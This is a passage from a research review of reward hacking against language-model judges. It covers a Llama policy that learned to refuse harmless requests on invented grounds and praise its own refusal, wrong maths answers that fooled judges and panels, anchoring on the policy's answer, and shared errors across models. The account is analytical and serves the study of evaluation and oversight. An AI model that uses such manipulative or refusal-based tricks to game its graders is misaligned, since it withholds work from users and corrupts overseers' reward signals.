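Liu and colleagues then read outputs from the Llama policy that had trained for 1,100 steps against the 4B judge. The policy refused harmless requests on invented grounds and added text praising the refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 examples they inspected. Training probably began to reinforce the strategy when the scores jumped late in the run. Someone who asked for an essay would get nothing useful from such an output, yet the gold-standard judge gave it close to full marks.

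The gold-standard judge missed this strategy even though its prompt included a rule to score manipulative outputs as very poor. The rule was there because preliminary runs had produced such outputs. Liu and colleagues then added rules against this specific strategy and tried changing the prompt's format, content and structure, but the judge still missed it.

The smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, did worse. Policies trained against it still peaked and then declined under the gold-standard judge, but their peak was higher and their decline less severe than those of policies trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

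### The same policy before GPT-4.1

Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which a model judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model from 2025, as the judge. GPT-4.1 played no part in training, and the benchmark's requests came from a different source than the training requests. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each system won, after a statistical adjustment for style. The baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly software and mathematics problems.

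| System | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

Both trained Llama policies relied on manipulative text. The policy trained against a pairwise judge, which picks the better of two answers, won 86.2% of the hard prompts, more than GPT-4.1's own answers won with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Without the style adjustment, it won 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. Liu and colleagues give no score for the original Llama-3.1-8B, but a related tuned model with 70 billion parameters won 8.2% on hard prompts.

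These results suggest that a judge isn't safe just because it is much stronger than the policy. The policy learned to hack a small judge during training, and its outputs also persuaded the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1, two much stronger judges whose verdicts it never received. The gold-standard judge is a far better reasoner than the Llama policy and has 15 times as many parameters, though it uses only some of them for each token.

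These results don't rule out every form of the gap account. A stronger policy might have found the strategy well before step 700, and Liu and colleagues did not vary policy strength in a way that would show this. The limited evidence suggests that something other than strength matters. The two Qwen policies did much worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, although Qwen3-4B performs strongly for its size. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. Both of the stronger judges are also OpenAI models from 2025, so newer judges, or judges from other developers, might have rejected these outputs.

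A second case of a small policy fooling a large judge turned up by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a blog post, describes training runs in which GPT-4o judged answers to factual questions from HotpotQA. In one run, with Qwen3-4B as the policy, judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% around step 400. Only 6.7% of the answers GPT-4o marked correct contained the reference answer. If containing the reference answer is a fair test of correctness, true accuracy was about 0.95 × 0.067, or 6%, and the policy had learned almost nothing except a formatting style that GPT-4o accepted.

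Three other policies in that project, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, looked normal, as did the runs that mixed in other rewards. Under the gap account, the larger policies should have been more likely to fool GPT-4o. One failure isn't enough to show that smaller policies are more likely to fool it, but it suggests that luck matters. A developer who tried only the larger policies would have concluded that GPT-4o was reliable.

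### Reasoning effort

Liu and colleagues also varied how long a judge reasons while keeping its size at 8B. They set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium and high effort, and distilled a separate judge from each. For a fairer comparison, they kept only the low- and medium-effort examples that the gold-standard judge had scored the same as at high effort.

They measured each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge using Krippendorff's alpha, here multiplied by 100:

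alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference. Identical scores give 100, and scores that match no better than chance give 0. The test set contained 738 answers.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

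On this test, agreement rises by about 2.8 points for each doubling in the number of tokens between low and medium effort, but by only about 1.5 points per doubling between medium and high.

The last 3.3 points of agreement came with larger differences in training. Policies trained with the low-effort judge earned high rewards sooner than those trained with the medium-effort judge, and their gold-standard scores showed worse hacking. Training with the medium-effort judge led to better gold-standard scores, especially when Qwen2.5 was the policy, but on average they were still lower than with the high-effort judge.

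This makes reasoning effort look like a form of judge capability that parameter counts don't measure. The three judges were the same size and were paired with the same policies, so the parameter ratio can't explain why training went differently. But the judges also had different amounts of training data, with about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and 164,000 for the high-effort judge. A longer chain of thought also gives a judge more of the gold-standard judge's reasoning to copy, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of thinking for longer from the benefit of copying more.

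*RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, also finds that policies improve when the judge uses more computation for each verdict. This supports using more computation in general, but it is weaker evidence that doing so reduces manipulation, because a judge could give better guidance on ordinary answers and still accept a manipulative one.

### Reasoning that nobody copied

To test whether the copying mattered, Liu and colleagues trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. Their training used the gold-standard scores but not the reasoning behind them, so the judges had to develop their own. The policies hacked these judges in much the same way as they hacked the non-reasoning ones. When the judge was Qwen3-4B without special training, which also reasoned before scoring, the policy's rewards kept rising while its gold-standard scores improved only slightly.

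Reasoning alone was therefore not enough. The 4B judge trained without distillation agreed with the gold-standard judge almost as well as the distilled one did (85.1 versus 85.9), so low general accuracy seems an unlikely explanation at that size.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving a non-reasoning 14B judge some of the gold-standard judge's thinking as rubrics. The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14B judge received it both during its own training and when it supplied rewards. The rubrics raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, and raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement far more, from 41.7 to 60.9. Policies still hacked the judge. A likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b wrote each rubric from the request alone, so it could list what a good essay should contain but could not take into account arguments in an unusual answer for that answer's own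 merit.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Choosing the better of two answers may be easier for a judge than scoring one on a scale. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to compare answers in pairs. They rewarded each of the policy's answers with its share of wins against the others in its group. The reasoning judge picked the same winner as the gold-standard judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge.

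Only the Llama policy trained against judges that compare answers in pairs, because this method is slow. A group of 8 answers contains 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with single scores. As with single scores, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it, while the policy trained against the reasoning judge beat GPT-4o more and more often according to the gold-standard judge. This second policy nearly matched o3 on Arena-Hard. Pairwise comparison did not stop manipulation and may have made it more effective, since the policy trained on single scores won less than half as many of the hard prompts. But the pairwise and single-score judges also differed in size, so the format may not be the whole cause.

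### What agreement misses

A developer choosing a judge would prefer the one that agrees best with a trusted standard. The next table ranks single-answer judges by this agreement and shows how their policies' gold-standard scores changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Keep rising |
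| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than with low effort, worse than with high |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Poor, with clear hacking |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Poor, with clear hacking |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Clear hacking, worse than with medium effort |

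Policies hacked the judge with the best agreement. The distilled 4B judge and the 8B judge without distillation have almost identical agreement but gave opposite results. Agreement does rank the judges correctly across the three levels of effort, perhaps because those judges are alike in every other respect.

A fixed test can miss a serious weakness in a judge because the answers that trigger it are rare. If one answer in a thousand would exploit the weakness, a test set of 738 answers has about a 48% chance of containing none, and a single one would barely change the average. Training against the judge can then make such answers common, as it did with Huang and colleagues' more accurate verifier.

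### Harder to fool, or fooled in the same way?

One explanation for the rising gold-standard scores is that reasoning makes a judge harder to fool. A judge that works through an answer has more chances to detect errors, so errors that a quick verdict would miss no longer earn reward, and the policy has to improve in other ways.

The other explanation is that the distilled judge inherited the gold-standard judge's weaknesses. Distillation trains it to reason like the gold-standard judge, which removes many of the errors that only the distilled judge would make. The errors that the policy can still learn to exploit are mostly ones both judges share, so both scores rise.

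The outputs rule out a strong version of the first explanation. Every policy ended with nearly the highest possible reward from its reasoning judge, and in the case Liu and colleagues examined most closely, the policy got that reward with useless text. Reasoning may still slow the hacking. Scores from the 1.7B reasoning judge rose more slowly than those from the non-reasoning one, and scores from the medium-effort judge rose more slowly than those from the low-effort one. But slower growth in reward doesn't necessarily mean slower hacking, because some of the early growth may come from real improvement.

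The judges that reasoned without distillation fit the second explanation better. If reasoning itself protected a judge, they should have held up at least somewhat better than non-reasoning judges, but Liu and colleagues saw similar hacking with both. The results on effort fit either explanation. The success against GPT-4.1 complicates the idea of inheritance, since that model had no part in producing the judge, and suggests that several language models share gpt-oss-120b's weakness. Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable lesson from the distillation result, that supervising a judge's reasoning step by step works better than supervising its verdicts alone. That lesson and inheritance could both be true, because a judge that faithfully reproduces another's reasoning will reproduce its bad judgments as well as its good ones.

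Wang has a small result on whether judges share weaknesses. A 3B Llama judge re-scored wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges in training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge (fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies), while answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges gave fractions between 0.07 and 0.36. Some of the answers behind the 7B figures were correct, so the difference is uncertain. If it holds up, errors that get past better judges are more likely to get past other judges too, and a second opinion from another model becomes less useful as the first judge improves.

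### When the gold-standard judge doesn't reason

The creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues comes closest to a replication, but its gold-standard judge, unlike the original's, doesn't reason. They trained the non-reasoning judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's verdicts directly, and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning on the same verdicts. There was no gold-standard reasoning to distil, so these reasoning judges resemble those that Liu and colleagues trained without distillation.

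At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge more often than non-reasoning judges did on a fixed set of stories, but training against them usually produced worse policies. Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge in eight settings with matching policy and judge sizes, and the non-reasoning judge led to the higher peak gold-standard rating in seven. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which means the gold-standard judge would prefer the better policy's story about two times in three. The difference in peaks was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings in only five of the eight settings. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost an average of 130 points after their peak, compared with 60 for policies trained against non-reasoning judges.

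Together, the two studies favour the inheritance explanation. The most successful judges were those that had copied the gold-standard judge's reasoning when it reasoned, and those that gave direct verdicts when it did the same. A general benefit from reasoning would not produce this reversal. Also, before any training on the gold-standard verdicts, the 4B reasoning judge led to a better peak than the 4B non-reasoning judge, and the order switched only after both had been trained on them.

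The reversal could have other causes. Raychev and colleagues used different training methods for the two kinds of judge, so the method may matter more than the reasoning. They also hypothesize that when stories become unlike those in the judges' training data, the judges revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 models, which the gold-standard judge shares. They suggest testing this by comparing the gold-standard judge with the untrained model it came from, on human stories and on stories from early and late in policy training. They have not run this test, and their one check with an outside judge was inconclusive.

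### Tasks with known answers

Mathematics problems have known correct answers, which avoids the problem of a fallible gold standard. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies on these problems with a judge that reasons through each step of a solution. In some runs, the policy learned to divert the judge from the real task, and the judge gave perfect scores to completely failed solutions while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. With other reward designs, the same approach produced policies that did better on competition problems than policies trained on the correct answers. The usefulness of a reasoning judge as a source of reward can evidently depend on details of the reward design that have little to do with how well the judge reasons.

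*Echo-N1* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from training for empathetic conversation. A judge that writes its evaluation as text stayed stable, while the policy severely hacked a reward model that outputs only a number. But the judge and the reward model were different models, so the advantage may not come from the written evaluation.

### Changing the judge during training

Liu and colleagues conclude that a robust judge probably has to change as the policy does. They suggest training it on manipulative outputs, updating its prompts and rubrics, or combining several judges. They test none of these ideas, and the failed attempts to fix the gold-standard judge's prompt are a reason to doubt that prompt updates alone would be enough.

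*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) tries a version of the first idea. Its judge trains in parallel with the policy and learns to tell the policy's answers from a set of good reference answers. The policy's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that its answer came from the reference set. If the policy settles on a trick that the references don't contain, the judge can learn to recognize it as training continues, and the trick stops earning a reward. The paper reports that this works when the judge is capable enough and continues to get enough training. But the method requires a supply of good answers, and it rewards resemblance to them, so a wrong answer that looks exactly like a good one would still earn a high reward.

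## Which wrong answers get past stronger judges, and why

A stronger judge usually accepts fewer wrong answers than a weaker one, but those that remain may be subtler. "Subtler" can mean several things. The error could be smaller, such as one wrong sum in an otherwise correct solution. Researchers can test this by classifying the mistakes that judges of different strength accept. The error could also take longer to find, because nothing looks wrong until the reader goes back to the question. Researchers can test this by timing human readers, or by giving one checker increasing room to reason and noting when it finds the fault. Or the error could fool other judges too, which researchers can test by showing accepted answers to a judge that wasn't used in training. An error can be subtle in one of these ways but not another. For example, a wrong sum takes seconds to check but may still fool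 many judges.

### The mistakes behind accepted answers

Wang sampled 20 answers from each of 11 pairings of policy and judge, leaving out the pairing with the smallest judge. The judge had accepted each answer, but the checking program had marked it wrong. An AI agent then classified the 220 answers by their first mistake. The most common was a wrong set-up (127 answers), where the numbers are right but the plan is wrong, for instance because a step is missing. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 had a misread quantity from the question. The next table gives the counts for the four judges that were paired with both policies, with 40 answers per judge.

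| Judge | Wrong set-up | Arithmetic slip | Misreading | Right or arguably right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 25 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 26 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 15 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 24 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Arithmetic slips were about as common under the 7B judge as under the 1.5B judge, which suggests that the weaker judge wasn't falling mainly for bad arithmetic that the stronger one caught. Slips made up 10 of 40 answers under the 1.5B judge, 12 of 40 under the 3B Qwen judge and 9 of 40 under the 7B judge. Excluding answers that were right or arguably right, the shares are 25%, 31% and 28%.

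This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that strong judges are fooled by a different kind of error. With 40 answers, a share of 25% has a confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. The categories also don't measure how obvious a mistake is, so a sum that is wrong by 10 counts the same as one that is wrong by thousands. And Wang classified only accepted answers, so the table doesn't show what share of the slips each judge accepted. That share could be larger for the weak judges if, for example, the policies trained against them wrote fewer slips.

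Of the 40 apparent errors that the 7B judge accepted, five were correct answers that the checking program had parsed incorrectly, and three were based on a reasonable reading of the question that differed from the one used in the answer key. A person who audits a stronger judge will spend a larger share of the time on cases where the judge was right.

The wrong answers that fooled the judge weren't long or elaborate either. In all 11 pairings, they were shorter on average than the wrong answers it rejected, for example 124 tokens compared with 146 under the 3B Qwen judge. Weak judges did accept some plainly defective answers. Late in training, the 1.5B judge accepted 88% of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers that were cut off by the length limit. But the manipulative refusals described earlier were also crude, and they fooled much stronger judges than any of Wang's.

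### A wrong sum that a 7B judge accepted

One of Wang's examples is a problem about three children who draw pictures. Randy draws 5, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. After 57 steps of training against the 7B judge, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The judge gave this answer a score of 0.82 out of 1, well inside the range it accepts.

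This slip is small, but anyone who repeats the addition sees it at once. The judge had to reply with a single word, so it could not repeat the addition in writing, and the rest of the solution was correct.

The 3B Qwen judge accepted a much worse-looking answer from the 0.5B policy. The question gives one city's population as 2,000 and asks for another's, which has to be worked out from that of a third city, Roseville. The policy calls Roseville "Riceville", calculates 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, and omits a doubling that the question asks for. It answers 1,550, while the right answer is 12,000. The two examples suggest that the better judge is harder to fool with obvious nonsense, but Wang picked them by hand. In a random draw of one answer per pairing, the 3B judge had accepted a solution that calculated 30% of 150 as 30, the 7B judge had accepted one that treated 4 feet 6 inches as 4.6 feet,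 and neither error is obviously subtler than the other.

The evidence that stronger judges are fooled by subtler errors is better when "subtler" means more able to fool other judges. In the transfer test described in the previous section, answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly worked on a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly worked. The types of mistake were similar under all three Qwen judges, so a count of slips and wrong set-ups doesn't explain why some answers are more persuasive to an outside judge.

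### Stronger policies make less obvious mistakes

How subtle an error is may depend more on the model that wrote it than on the judge that accepted it. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and marked one another's solutions. (This first author is not the Zhou who wrote *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.) The judges reasoned before each verdict and had no reference answer, and no policy trained against them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B; these are its false-positive rates (FPR). The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger models' mistakes did not simply come from a harder set of problems.

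Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for surface-level errors in the wrong solutions, such as basic miscalculations and contradictions, and found that these became rarer as the writers became stronger. In the solutions they examined by hand, strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Such errors are subtler in that they take longer to find, because a reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will find nothing wrong.

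GPT-4o was a better judge than Qwen2.5-7B when the writer was weak, but its advantage shrank as the writer became stronger, because both judges rejected fewer of its wrong answers. The pattern held with other judge prompts and with reasoning models as judges.

Labelling errors may explain some of this effect. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, so errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong, as they did with Wang's 7B judge. Zhou and colleagues used a second check to catch correct answers that their program had misread, which reduces this problem but can't correct the key. A fall from 68% to 17% is probably too large for labelling errors alone to explain.

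Wang's starting figures show the same pattern, even though the stronger policy did not fool a given judge faster. Before training, all four judges that faced both policies accepted a larger share of the stronger 1.5B policy's wrong answers, by 6 to 11 percentage points. The fooled fraction leaves this difference out because it measures only the rise from the starting rate. A stronger policy may therefore start with more convincing mistakes without learning any faster to make them more convincing. The difference at the start supports the gap account, at least for untrained policies, and experiments with only two small policies could easily understate it.

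### A model that marks its own work

Zhou's study is the most detailed on how training changes the mistakes themselves. Zhou used one model as both policy and judge, an arrangement known as self-play. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions, then marked them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, the method Raychev and colleagues used for stories. Most runs had two rounds.

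Zhou compared the final answers with the answer key but kept this check, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor, out of both the prompts and the training. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that a 4B model passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20. When training ran for five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not clearly improve.

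A model that marks its own work could raise its pass rate simply by becoming more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze a copy of the original model and had it mark wrong answers produced before and after training. On a smaller set of 128 questions, its FPR rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The newly convincing answers were shorter on average than the earlier ones, tidily structured, and wrong in their arithmetic. In a control run, Zhou based the preferences on the answer key instead of the judge. The judge's overstatement of accuracy then stayed level and accuracy rose by about 3 points, which suggests that training on the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method itself, caused the overstatement to grow.

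The policy and the judge start as the same model, so by parameter count the capability gap is zero at every size. On the gap account, larger pairs should therefore do no better than smaller ones. The results fit that prediction, with the frozen judge's FPR rising to 0.89 for the 4B model, 0.93 for the 8B and 0.89 for the 14B. This is only weak evidence against the judge account, though, because the 14B judge's starting FPR (0.60) was barely better than the 4B judge's (0.65). The 8B result is harder to reconcile with the judge account, because that judge had the lowest starting FPR of the three (0.44) and ended with the highest.

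Chance also plays a part. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

### A better policy leaves fewer wrong answers to accept

Zhou's formula for the pass rate, introduced earlier, also shows how far a judge overstates a policy's accuracy. With A for accuracy and FNR for the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that the judge rejects), it is

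pass rate = A × (1 − FNR) + (1 − A) × FPR

Subtracting A from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's accuracy:

pass rate − A = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. Before training, the 4B model had an accuracy of 0.209 and an FPR of 0.651. It accepted 96.4% of right answers, so its FNR was 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507. The measured pass rate was 0.716, which is also 0.507 above the accuracy.

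The overstatement can't exceed the policy's error rate, 1 − A. If training doesn't change accuracy, this limit is the policy's error rate before training. The table compares the limit with what Zhou measured after training.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Overstatement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
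| 4B, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

A stronger policy gives fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept, so the overstatement shrinks even if the judge is no harder to fool. In the single run where the 4B model could reason before answering, the overstatement was small because the model made so few mistakes, but the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers after training.

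This effect and the one that Zhou and colleagues found work in opposite directions. Suppose, using invented accuracies, that a weak policy gets 50 of 100 questions right and a strong one gets 85. Suppose also that the judge accepts 32% of the weak policy's wrong answers and 83% of the strong policy's, as Qwen2.5-72B did with its two writers. The judge then accepts 16 wrong answers from the weak policy and about 12 from the strong one. These totals are similar, but the judge caught 34 of the weak policy's mistakes and only about 3 of the strong policy's. On harder questions the strong policy would make more mistakes, and the number accepted could be much higher.

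So the danger depends on how often the policy is wrong on the questions it faces. Neither its general strength nor the benchmark's difficulty alone determines that. On hard competition problems, with reasoning allowed, the 4B model was right 64% of the time, and before any training the judge overstated its accuracy by only 0.086. On programming problems, a 1.7B model, also with reasoning allowed, was right 30% of the time, and the judge overstated its accuracy by 0.275.

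### The same wrong answers before larger judges

Zhou tested whether other judges would have caught the 4B model's errors by having several of them mark its answers from before and after training. None of these judges had supplied any reward. The last column of the table gives the fooled fraction, calculated here from Zhou's figures.

| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
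| Qwen3, 4B (the judge used in training) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.17 |

After training against the 4B judge, the policy's wrong answers also fooled all the other judges more often. The 14B judge, which has 3.5 times as many parameters as the policy, still accepted 77% of them. The errors were hard for the judges to detect, although most were plain arithmetic mistakes.

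Size helped somewhat. The fooled fraction fell steadily from the 4B to the 14B Qwen judge, and the policy can't explain the difference because all three Qwen judges graded the same answers. The Llama judge changed least, by about as much as Wang's Llama judge did for answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges. But it also became less useful, because the share of right answers it accepted fell from 75% to 65%.

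Requiring several judges to agree gave little protection. A panel of the 4B Qwen judge, the Llama judge and the Gemma judge failed an answer if any of them rejected it. After training, the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the run shown here, and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% in that run, the product of their FPRs (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

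Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Making an answer look more plausible then makes every judge more likely to accept it. Any panel also becomes more likely to accept it, provided that an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer. If the model is right, training against the panel won't solve the problem. When Zhou tried this, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14B judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

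### Why the ability to solve a problem doesn't protect a judge

The 4B judge solved 93% of these problems when it worked alone and had room to reason, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers that the policy showed it. In the earlier experiments with fixed arguments, judges also accepted wrong answers to questions they could answer, but the difference between solving and judging is much larger here.

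A judge can grade a solution without working out its own answer, just by checking that the steps are in order and the tone is right. If training rewards the policy for whatever passes this kind of check, the judge's ability to solve the problem doesn't affect the reward.

Zhou prompted the 4B judge to recompute the answer independently and to reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

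How far a judge really works independently can be checked with a short argument. Suppose a judge finds its own answer without any influence from the policy's, and accepts only if the two match. If the policy's answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by giving the same wrong answer itself. It must therefore have failed to solve the problem, so

FPR ≤ 1 − solving accuracy

where the solving accuracy covers the problems that the policy got wrong. At 93%, the FPR can be at most 7%. It will usually be lower still, because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy and not just any mistake. An FPR of 71.9% is ten times the limit, so the judge can't have been working in this way, whatever the prompt told it to do. Zhou concludes that the policy's answer had influenced the judge's own, which psychologists call anchoring.

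### Making the judge commit first

Zhou then made the judge write "My answer:" followed by a number before comparing answers, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if it matched that number. The judge could still see the policy's answer. The FPR fell from 0.719 to 0.012, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. A Llama judge given the same procedure had an FPR of about 0.035. Hiding the policy's answer worked equally well. On the full test set, the 4B judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after the policy's training.

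The visible-answer test changed the rule for accepting an answer as well as the early commitment, although Zhou describes only the commitment as having changed. A match now decided the verdict, whereas the standard judge chose a score. The standard judge also had little room to calculate, because its whole output was limited to 256 tokens and it had to give the score before the explanation. The result shows that the complete procedure works on these problems, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from resisting anchoring and how much from doing the calculation and having to abide by its result. This may be why telling judges to find their own answer first helped only modestly in the image experiments by Cai and colleagues, where the judge still chose the verdict.

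The procedure also works as a reward. When the 4B policy trained on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds and three runs. This reward prevented hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed.

With a judge of this kind, the limit on the FPR depends on how well the judge can solve the problems that the policy gets wrong, not on the policy's skill at presentation. This is close to the judge account, and it means that the procedure needs a capable judge. Zhou tested this on programming problems, where a 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each problem and the judge chose among those it accepted. This involved no training, but selection, like training, favours answers that the judge rates highly. When the 1.7B model judged its own programs, it overstated the success rate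 of the chosen ones by 0.59. The next table shows the results when the judges first wrote their own solutions.

| Judge | Overstatement, ordinary marking | Overstatement, own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3, 14B | not measured | 0.225 |

Committing to its own solution first made the 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, but the 14B judge did no better than the 8B judge, and much overstatement remained. Correct programs can differ, so the judge couldn't accept or reject an answer by checking whether it exactly matched its own, and the bound above no longer applied.

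The main limit on the finding is that the procedure works best on questions with a short, exact answer, such as a whole number. For an essay or a piece of advice, a judge can write its own version first, but a difference between the two versions doesn't mean either is wrong. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, and leaves this to future work.

Zhou's most striking figures also come from an artificial setting. To create many wrong answers without changing the task, Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning mode and required a final answer and a brief outline in a fixed format. This kept its accuracy near 20% on problems it mostly solves when allowed to reason. A developer would not normally train a policy this way, but might well train one on tasks where it usually fails. The programming results suggest that similar problems arise there even when the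 policy's performance is not deliberately suppressed.

### Mistakes that judge and policy share

If a judge solves each problem first and accepts only matching answers, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. How often this happens depends on how similar the two models' errors are. Even models from different developers often agree on the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. If a judge fails on 20% of the questions that a policy gets wrong, and accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept at most 20% of the policy's wrong answers. It would accept about 7% if the two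 chose wrong options at random, but 12% if they agreed 60% of the time.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The measure is

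similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right on 64% by chance and would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/0.347, or about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also counts how confident the models are.)

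Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. They checked whether the rise occurred because accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where errors might be more alike, and found that difficulty explained little of it.

They also found that ordinary judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, rated Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Every judge gave higher marks to more similar models, and the correlation persisted after allowing for the models' accuracy. In two of the three families with several sizes, the correlation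 was weaker for larger judges. It fell from 0.60 to 0.42 between the 7B and 72B Qwen judges and from 0.65 to 0.45 between the 8B and 70B Llama judges, but was 0.65 for both Gemma judges.

A larger judge may therefore be less biased towards models like itself but more likely to share the errors of other strong models. Both studies measured finished models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show which effect matters more in training. Goel and colleagues also point out that their results are correlations. A direct test would need to make a judge less similar to a policy without changing the judge's ability, and nobody has done this yet.

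Kim and colleagues found that a judge that grades answers against its own overrates weaker models, because it passes the mistakes it shares with them. It underrates stronger models, because it fails them on questions that they get right and it gets wrong. So a judge that falls behind its policy would reject more of the policy's correct answers, but would not necessarily accept more wrong ones.

Shared errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured how often ten judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information is

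n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

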